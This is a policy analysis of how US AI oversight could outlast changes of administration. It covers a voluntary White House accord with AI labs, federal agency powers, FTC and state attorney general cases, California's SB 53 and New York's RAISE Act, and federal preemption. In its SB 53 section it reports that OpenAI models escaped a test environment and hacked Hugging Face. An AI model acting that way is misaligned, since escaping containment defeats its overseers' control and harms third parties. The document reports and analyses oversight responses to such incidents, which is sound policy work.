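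If the companies carry out the accord, many of them would work differently. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on involving internal auditors. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

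A task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, handles the government's side. The FTC chairman also helps lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

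The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them, and each leaves something important undecided:

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Whether the team can delay a release |
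| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish, and who will see it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | When the controls must be working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides that a standard is high enough |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the review happens, since it is only an aim |

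The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses "will aim to" for the board committee, but "agreed" for the companies' commitments to form the team and hire the auditor. The whole accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the distinction has little legal effect.

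The accord sets no fine or other penalty for missing a deadline. A company that missed one might face bad publicity, an angry president or questions from its investors. If it falsely told customers it had hired an auditor, the FTC could treat that as deception. The FTC would have a much harder time acting against a company that openly admitted being late.

### Whether demand for oversight outlasts an order

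Trump signed his own AI testing order a little over sixteen months after revoking Biden's order. Some of the new tasks are similar to those in the revoked order, according to the Congressional Research Service. This supports the optimistic view that demand for AI oversight comes from what the models can do and will return whoever is president. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

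The optimists are probably right that demand for oversight comes back. An administration that prided itself on removing rules had little reason to start testing models unless it thought the danger was real. But this is only one reversal by one president, and the oversight that returned was narrower. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also isn't clear how much the administration had changed its mind about regulation. The Future of Life Institute saw the May plan as recognition "that Big Tech cannot self-regulate", yet in September Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

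Demand can also return too late. During those sixteen months, developers kept releasing stronger models, and no order required or even invited them to let the government test a model before its release. The next gap might end with a serious accident instead of a warning.

Skeptics reply that unpublished voluntary terms can't be enforced or inherited. They are right about enforcement, because nobody can hold a company to a promise without having read it.

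The claim about inheritance is too strong, because the NSA's benchmark, test results and trained staff would remain under a new president, much as the AI Safety Institute outlasted the order behind it. The companies' commitments are more fragile. White House papers normally go to the National Archives when a president leaves, so new officials might not have the terms unless an agency kept a copy. A company could also say that it had made its promise to the previous administration.

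Publishing the benchmark's test questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, so there is good reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to the companies' duties, the deadlines or the names of those taking part, so the administration could publish all of these and keep the test classified.

### Drafting a commitment that outlives its sponsor

Publication is the easiest protection, but it helps only if readers can tell whether a company has complied. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also want commitments to fit what each company does, since a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that doesn't develop models. They suggest a public progress report, for example six months after signing.

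Deadlines should cover finishing a task as well as starting it. A company can hire an auditor by December 31 and still have no audit a year later. The text should also specify what the company must do if it is late, even if that is only to explain the delay publicly.

The evidence should go to a recipient likely to outlast the administration. The task force has 120 days for its work. If the count began when it adopted its charter, that period ends around February 12, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The forum could easily outlast the task force, but it belongs to the companies. It would be better to send the evidence to a permanent agency office, with a copy to someone outside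 the executive branch, such as a congressional committee.

A company can also write the promise into its own rules. If the board puts the duty into a committee's charter, it remains after the president leaves, though a later board can remove it. Including it in the company's published safety framework can also give it legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. If they logged every change and the reasons for it, any weakening would at least be visible. A contract offers stronger protection, because a customer who has paid for a yearly audit can demand one whatever happens in Washington.

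The accord's promise to hire an auditor could be redrafted along these lines:

> By December 31, 2026, the company will publish the name of its auditor and the models the audit will cover. By June 30, 2027, it will publish the auditor's conclusions and send the full report to the offices named below. If it misses either date, it will publish the reason within 14 days. These duties continue until a federal law covers the same subject. The board will give 60 days' public notice, with reasons, before changing them.

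Most of this adds little burden for a company that already intends to have the audit done. Drafters can also borrow wording that a competitor already uses. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Firmer wording may still deter companies from signing. A demand for published audits in September might have left the accord with fewer than six signatures. A sponsor can avoid this by getting the signatures first and adding the details later, as the White House did when it set deadlines nine weeks after the signing. The details need to be in place before the sponsor loses interest or leaves office.

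## Using powers that federal agencies already hold

A company can decline a voluntary commitment, but it has much less choice when an agency uses a power that Congress has already delegated. That power also stays in law when a new president takes office, though the new administration can change whether it is used and against whom.

### Finding a power that fits

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, July 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, is the most useful starting list. It concludes that the government could not track and license advanced AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release without a new law, but it ranks eleven sets of existing authorities by likely usefulness. The list is deliberately broad and includes a 1934 provision on devices that emit electromagnetic radiation,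 which a president might stretch to close data centers in an emergency, though no president has ever used it.

Licensing is an ambitious goal, and a power too weak to support it may still do one of the four jobs of oversight well. An official can work through the list like this:

1. Find a statute that covers both the company and the conduct. Check which agency holds the power and whether the statute expires.
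2. Decide which job the power can do: setting requirements, finding out what developers do, checking that information, or penalizing failure.
3. Choose the instrument. A rule binds a whole industry and an enforcement case binds one company. An information demand suits an agency that doesn't yet know the facts, and guidance explains how officials read existing law.
4. Estimate how long the plan will take and compare that with the time left in the president's term. Then ask how far it departs from what the agency has done with the statute before, because a court is more likely to stop a big departure.

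Suppose an official wants frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. An information demand is the natural choice because the goal is to learn what happened. The FTC could send one if the incidents might harm consumers, and the Commerce Department could if they affect national defense. Either agency could do so within months. A permanent duty to report would need a rule, which might take two years and then be challenged in court.

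These are the most usable powers on the list:

| Power | Jobs it suits | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information requests | Finding out | No regular AI reporting duty; the power expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Setting requirements | Permanent, but needs the president's approval |
| Export Administration Regulations | Setting requirements, penalizing | In heavy use for chips; the 2025 controls on model weights are gone |
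| FTC Act, section 5: unfair and deceptive practices | Penalizing, checking through audits | In use, with OpenAI and Anthropic under investigation |
| FTC Act, section 6(b): industry studies | Finding out | In use, most visibly on companion chatbots |

Bullock and colleagues also thought well of two other powers. Conditions on federal money, like government contracts, work only on companies that want the money. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law, covers only dealings with foreign countries or people. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, so judges may scrutinize its other uses too.

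### Information requests under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the act. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has mostly used it to survey defense-related industries. Before the Biden administration, the department had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

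The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 took effect in January 2024 (Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). A rule that the Commerce Department never finished would have made the reports quarterly. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule covered plans for the next six months to train any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or to run a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that speed would take about twelve days to train a model at the 10^26 threshold, so the two tests would have covered roughly the same companies.

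Republican officials and some industry groups argued that the act is about production and can't support safety rules. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, since testing is part of making any sophisticated product. They were more concerned that earlier surveys were one-time requests, while Biden's order required reports indefinitely. A future administration could reduce the legal risk by sending a new survey each year. It would still have little leverage over companies, because the maximum fine for willfully refusing to answer is $10,000, although a year in prison is also possible. The act also generally keeps answers confidential, so outsiders couldn't check them.

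A more basic problem is that the power keeps expiring. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the act since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the next expiry from September 30 to December 11. It was part of a stopgap law that passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Government funding also runs out on December 11, so if Congress fails to act, the Commerce Department could lose the legal power and most of the staff who use it on the same day.

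The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that a few sections of the act never expire. One is section 708, which lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggested that developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree on a pace for larger training runs. The Pentagon already wants such agreements to address supply chain problems. In *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, Roque (2026) quoted the official responsible as saying the agreements would let companies "essentially collude". An AI safety agreement under section 708 would depend on the White House as much as the September accord does, but it would remove the worry about antitrust suits, which the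 accord leaves in place.

The act can serve very different aims. In February 2026 it was part of a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic, whose chief executive had objected to unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). Anyone who argues for a broad reading of the act to support safety testing should expect other officials to use that reading for other purposes.

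### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and data need a license to leave the country. It can act quickly, without consulting the public first, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. In August 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, and required a license for certain chips bound for China and Russia, effective immediately. Nvidia later redesigned its chips to stay under a new set of limits, and in October 2023 BIS restricted the redesigned versions with a rule that took effect within days.

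BIS can drop its own rules just as fast. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide and covered the weights of some closed models. Companies had until May 15 to meet most of its requirements. On May 13 the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials to ignore them, according to a timeline by BTW Media. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for 18 months. A draft replacement reached White House review, but the department withdrew it in March 2026. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration.

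The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, with 60 days for public comments afterward. The rule closes a gap in the chip controls by requiring a license to supply overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the agency that holds a power may not be the one deciding how to use it.

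Export controls do little to make American models safer at home. They can keep chips from a foreign developer, but they don't require a domestic one to test its product. They also generally exempt published information, including model weights that a company posts for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of the weights once they are posted.

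BIS could try to require a license to publish model weights, but in the 1990s courts struck down similar limits on encryption software as a restraint on free speech. Bullock and colleagues think the case for restricting weights is stronger, because humans can't read them. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the question remains open.

### Legal limits on old powers

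In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide the best reading of an unclear statute themselves, rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. This weakens an agency's legal position if it relies on a vague phrase in an old statute to cover AI. But the Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave a choice to an agency, and that words like "appropriate" are a sign that it has. Section 705 lets the president gather information "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", so it should hold up in court better than most existing powers.

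The FTC's power over unfair practices is more open to legal challenge. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. In 2021 guidance, the FTC called it unfair to use a model that does more harm than good, without requiring that the injury be substantial or hard for consumers to avoid. Bullock and colleagues doubted that a court would accept this looser test.

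The major questions doctrine is a second legal constraint. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it settles a matter of vast economic or political significance. Opponents would invoke the doctrine if the FTC tried to license every frontier model, or if the president rationed chips to developers that passed a safety review. A demand for documents from five developers would probably not trigger it. Small, familiar steps are safer in court, but they cover less of the industry.

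Congress can also cancel a new rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. A resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber and can't be filibustered, but the president has to sign it. The agency then may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. Congress canceled 16 rules under the act in 2017 and 2018. The next Congress can cancel rules issued in roughly the last five months of a presidency, so an agency that wants an AI rule to survive January 2029 should finish it by early summer 2028.

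The Congressional Review Act covers some guidance too. In 2018 Congress canceled a five-year-old Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans, which it could still do because the bureau had never formally submitted the bulletin. Agencies can prevent such late cancellations by sending important guidance to Congress when they issue it, which starts the limited period Congress has to cancel it under the act. The act doesn't cover orders against individual companies.

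These times are rough, but they show how the main instruments compare:

| Instrument | Time to make | Fastest way to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with comments first | One to three years | An instruction not to enforce it, the same day; formal repeal usually takes another rule | The FTC took 26 months to write its rule on impersonation scams |
| Rule with comments afterward | Weeks to months | As above | The November 2026 chip rule |
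| Settlement order | Often a year or more of investigation, then about three months | A vote of the commission to reopen it | Rytr, an AI writing company: final in December 2024, set aside in December 2025 |
| Guidance | Days to months | Withdrawal or replacement, the same day | OMB's 2024 AI memos, replaced in April 2025 |

A rule can also fail because the agency skipped a step. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's rule on canceling subscriptions, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency hadn't published a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits.

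A settlement order avoids many of these problems. The company has agreed to it, so there is no appeal, and an FTC order normally lasts 20 years. A first violation of section 5 usually carries no fine, but breaking an order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. But an order binds only one company, and its competitors may not change anything.

### Independent commissions after Trump v. Slaughter

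Congress traditionally shielded an agency from a hostile president by putting several commissioners in charge and allowing their removal only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this design for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving such a reason, and Slaughter sued.

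On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court under some 80 statutes, and the Court considered this work plainly executive.

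The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). Jones Day (2026) describes this as a narrow exception based on a long tradition of independent monetary policy. The ruling leaves open how much other executive power the Federal Reserve can exercise while its governors keep that protection. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests that the exception may be unique. AI oversight has no such tradition, so a new AI commission would struggle to claim the same treatment.

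Congress could still create an AI commission with several members and staggered terms, but the president could fire a member who refused to drop a case. Supporters of the ruling see this control as its purpose. The majority argued that officials insulated from the president don't become neutral experts and often end up taking direction from Congress instead, which is a fair warning about commissions in general. But the ruling also makes oversight by a commission less durable, because the commission's priorities can now change as fast as those of any cabinet department.

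The opinion leaves an opening only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that tested models with developers' consent and published the results might qualify, but probably not if it could also issue subpoenas or fines. Congress could therefore give testing and publication to a protected body and leave penalties to other agencies, the states or private plaintiffs. No court has approved such an arrangement for AI, so the law should also set fixed publication dates, which would make interference visible if the protection failed.

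The firings also left some agencies without quorums. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, including discrimination by hiring software, lost its three-member quorum in January 2025 and regained it in October. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of the year. The FTC kept voting with only two commissioners, because its quorum is a majority of whoever is in office. A new commission would benefit from the same rule, although it also lets a president run the agency through a couple of loyal appointees.

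Staff losses weaken agencies more gradually. The FTC lost about a tenth of its employees between the start of the 2025 fiscal year and that fall's shutdown. In April 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can act against unfair lending algorithms, tried to lay off nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees before a court intervened. A short-staffed agency can still issue subpoenas, but it may not have enough lawyers and engineers to review the responses.

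### The FTC's record on AI

The FTC's early AI cases were about data and deception. Its orders against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019, the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and the children's weight-loss app Kurbo in 2022 required them to delete models or algorithms built with improperly collected data. The FTC had also brought many cases over poor data security, most of which ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. Bullock and colleagues proposed a similar approach to AI safety, in which the FTC would argue that releasing a powerful model without reasonable precautions is unfair, and the developer would settle by accepting audits. No court has tested that argument.

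In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases together. Most involved plain deception, such as DoNotPay's advertising of a "robot lawyer". In another, the FTC argued that Rytr had supplied the means for deceiving people by selling a writing tool that customers could use to generate fake reviews. Both Republican commissioners dissented in that case. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review its past AI cases, and that December the commission, by then without Democrats, set the Rytr order aside. It said the original complaint hadn't shown a violation and the order burdened innovation. This was a significant loss for AI safety, because Bullock and colleagues had hoped to use the same theory against a lab whose product criminals foreseeably misuse.

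The FTC continued its AI enforcement, however. It finalized the DoNotPay order in February 2025 and brought new cases over exaggerated claims about AI products. In September 2025 it used section 6(b), which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, to make seven companies explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

In 2024 Bullock and colleagues saw little sign that the FTC wanted a broader role in AI safety, but that has changed. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported an investigation of both companies on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents they hadn't previously disclosed. On October 14 the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency requested records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials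 and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their own records show. That would be an ordinary deception case, with a much stronger legal basis than a claim that the models themselves are unfair. The investigation could still take a long time. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The FTC can also close the investigation without bringing a case.

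For deception, this record shows that the power lasts while its aims change. Both administrations punished false claims about AI under the same statute. The more contested uses fared worse, and the Rytr theory lasted only a year. In 2023 the FTC promised to "vigorously enforce" the law against discriminatory algorithms, but in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. One change of administration is weak evidence either way. The same FTC that dropped the Rytr order is now investigating safety incidents, which suggests that events can lead an agency to act even when its leadership stays the same.

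The president's control over the FTC makes selective enforcement easier. Anthropic had already been in a public dispute with the Pentagon when the FTC opened its investigation. There is no public evidence that the investigation is retaliation, and it covers OpenAI and other companies too. But after *Slaughter*, the president could immediately fire a commissioner who refused an order to pursue one company and spare another.

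If the investigation ends in settlements, the FTC can make them harder to undo. It can base each one on a specific false statement by the company, a kind of case both administrations have supported. It can also file the settlement in federal court, as the government did with Kurbo, so that a later commission would need a judge's approval to change it. A state attorney general who joined the suit could keep enforcing the order even if the FTC stopped.

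## Relying on state officials and foreign law

A president can remove an FTC commissioner but not a state attorney general, and a lapse in federal funding doesn't close a state's justice department. Anyone who expects federal dysfunction therefore has good reason to rely partly on state and foreign governments for AI oversight. They can act now, mostly under existing laws. But some have already yielded to political pressure.

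### What attorneys general can do with existing law

Every state has a consumer protection statute that bans deceptive business practices, and most of them also ban unfair ones. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can usually demand documents, sue for a penalty on each violation and ask a judge to order changes. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Attorneys general also apply older laws on professional licensing, privacy and advertising to AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

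Trump told federal agencies to give work on discriminatory algorithms low priority, but Massachusetts has continued it. In July 2025 the state announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, under state consumer protection and fair lending laws. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated lending models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. Earnest agreed to set up a system for governing and testing the models.

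The states' largest AI cases so far are against OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts on October 14, 2026. They mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and letting minors come to harm. The states want civil penalties, deletion of data and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Because they filed separately, local juries could hear the cases, and OpenAI can't end all eight by persuading one judge. OpenAI might also have to adopt eight different sets of safeguards.

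Arizona's complaint goes well beyond child safety. The state also claims that OpenAI failed to secure its testing environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. No court has decided whether consumer protection law reaches that far. If it does, a state with no AI safety statute could still penalize a developer for losing control of a model.

Penalties under these laws can grow quickly. Arizona's statute allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so if a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Judges rarely award the maximum, but the possibility encourages companies to settle. In August 2026, a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta over harm from Instagram and Facebook (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative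 $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The settlement still needs court approval. The main group of states sued in October 2023, so even this success took almost three years. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

Some companies will fail before states finish enforcing the law against them. Several states began investigating Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after a 2024 lawsuit blamed its chatbots for a child's suicide. They found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, but by October 2026 the company was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general opposed its plan to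 auction the platform on December 1. The sale would include the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Bankruptcy law generally lets states keep enforcing consumer protection rules, but they have to wait with other creditors for any money. A state that wants safety limits to last should get them into a court order early, with a term that binds any later owner.

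Attorneys general can also misuse this power. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general accused Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta of possible consumer deception because chatbots had ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. Seven of the eight states suing OpenAI have Republican attorneys general, as do all 15 states in an August inquiry into one of its security incidents. This partisan imbalance doesn't make the cases unfounded, and the Meta and Character.AI coalitions were bipartisan. A bipartisan coalition is harder to dismiss as a political attack, and its case is less likely to end because of one election.

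### Purchasing orders and insurance bulletins

A governor can set conditions on what the state buys without waiting for the legislature. In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Vendors would have to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. They would write these explanations themselves, but a vendor that misrepresented its safeguards could face claims under existing laws on fraud in government contracting, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

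California's AI order asked for recommendations, which the governor could decide whether to adopt, and created no enforceable rights. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* overstated its effect by arguing that vendors must meet California's standard or lose a market they can't afford to leave. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and a successor can revoke the order as easily as a new president can revoke a federal one.

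The order may still be useful if the federal government punishes a company unfairly. California's chief information security officer will review federal decisions that label a company a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon labeled Anthropic. If the officer finds a decision improper, state agencies can keep buying from that company.

In December 2023, the national association of state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued some version of it. The bulletin explains that existing laws against unfair insurance practices apply to decisions made with AI. It tells insurers to keep a written program for managing their models, including those they buy from vendors, and lists the records an examiner may request. To answer an examiner's questions about a purchased model, an insurer will need information from the developer.

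A bulletin is guidance, so a new commissioner can withdraw it. But the laws behind it are unusually well protected from Congress. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally doesn't displace state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. The bulletin concerns how insurers treat their customers, so it does little about catastrophic risk. The demands insurers make of the companies they cover are a separate mechanism.

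### The frontier laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The main terms of the first two are:

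| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
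| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. But the California Assembly analysis of the bill notes that it prescribes no particular standard for how safe a model must be and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

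The law's defenders see this as a sensible way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. Government checking is the weaker part. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

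The best-known compliance dispute of the law's first year started this way. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, noticed that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and pointed to evaluations under a different internal framework, which the watchdog says leaves out loss of control.

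If the watchdog is right and a court counts each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. The watchdog can't sue, so the attorney general decides whether to bring a case. The dispute gives other developers one more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

SB 53 did not cover a more serious event at all. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires companies to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Consumer protection law has been more flexible. Iowa led the 15-state inquiry into the hack, and Arizona's suit includes hacking incidents among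 its claims.

California has started to respond. In August OpenAI itself asked the state to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) to ask officials for advice on changing the law, including on reporting of loss-of-control incidents, a verified "kill switch" and independent verifiers stationed inside large developers. Only the legislature can make those changes. The order also sets deadlines in May and December 2027 for work that state law already requires, so that part should outlast Newsom's term.

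Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reporting system works. People can't obtain incident reports through public records requests, and even the versions that go to legislators and the governor may have parts removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish its first anonymous summaries in 2027. There is also some reason to doubt California's capacity to evaluate frontier models, which is much harder than listing the software its agencies use. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), state officials reported in 2025 that their agencies used no high-risk AI systems, then found six a year later.

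### What can and can't override a state law

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the Commerce Department to evaluate them. It also threatened to restrict some federal money, including broadband grants, for states with AI laws the administration considers onerous.

The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and a president's instructions to the executive branch are none of these. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush couldn't use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules, even to comply with an international court's judgment. Three other things can displace state law:

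- **A federal statute.** Congress can say that it preempts state law, or pass a law that conflicts with state law.
- **An agency rule.** It must rest on power that Congress delegated. The December order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI, but the commission's powers concern communications, and a court may not accept that they cover AI safety.
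- **A court decision that the state law is unconstitutional.** The administration argues that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce. That became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of them raised in other states.

A free speech challenge may be a greater danger to SB 53 than one based on interstate commerce. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would reply that test results and safety procedures are facts about a product, but that argument is stronger for some parts of the law than for others.

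The threat to withhold federal funding also has limits. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but an agency needs authority from Congress to add its own, and states must know the conditions when they accept the money. A state could sue and win, though it might wait years for the grant.

Federal pressure can help weaken a state law without a court victory. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Federal pressure was only part of the reason. Colorado had already delayed the original law in 2025, months before Trump's order, because of business objections and the governor's doubts.

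Congress could preempt state laws outright, but it has repeatedly stopped short:

| When | Proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A moratorium on state AI laws in the main budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill | Negotiators left it out |
| June 2026 | The Obernolte-Trahan draft, with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Not enacted |
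| September 2026 | A Senate draft that would create a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Not enacted |

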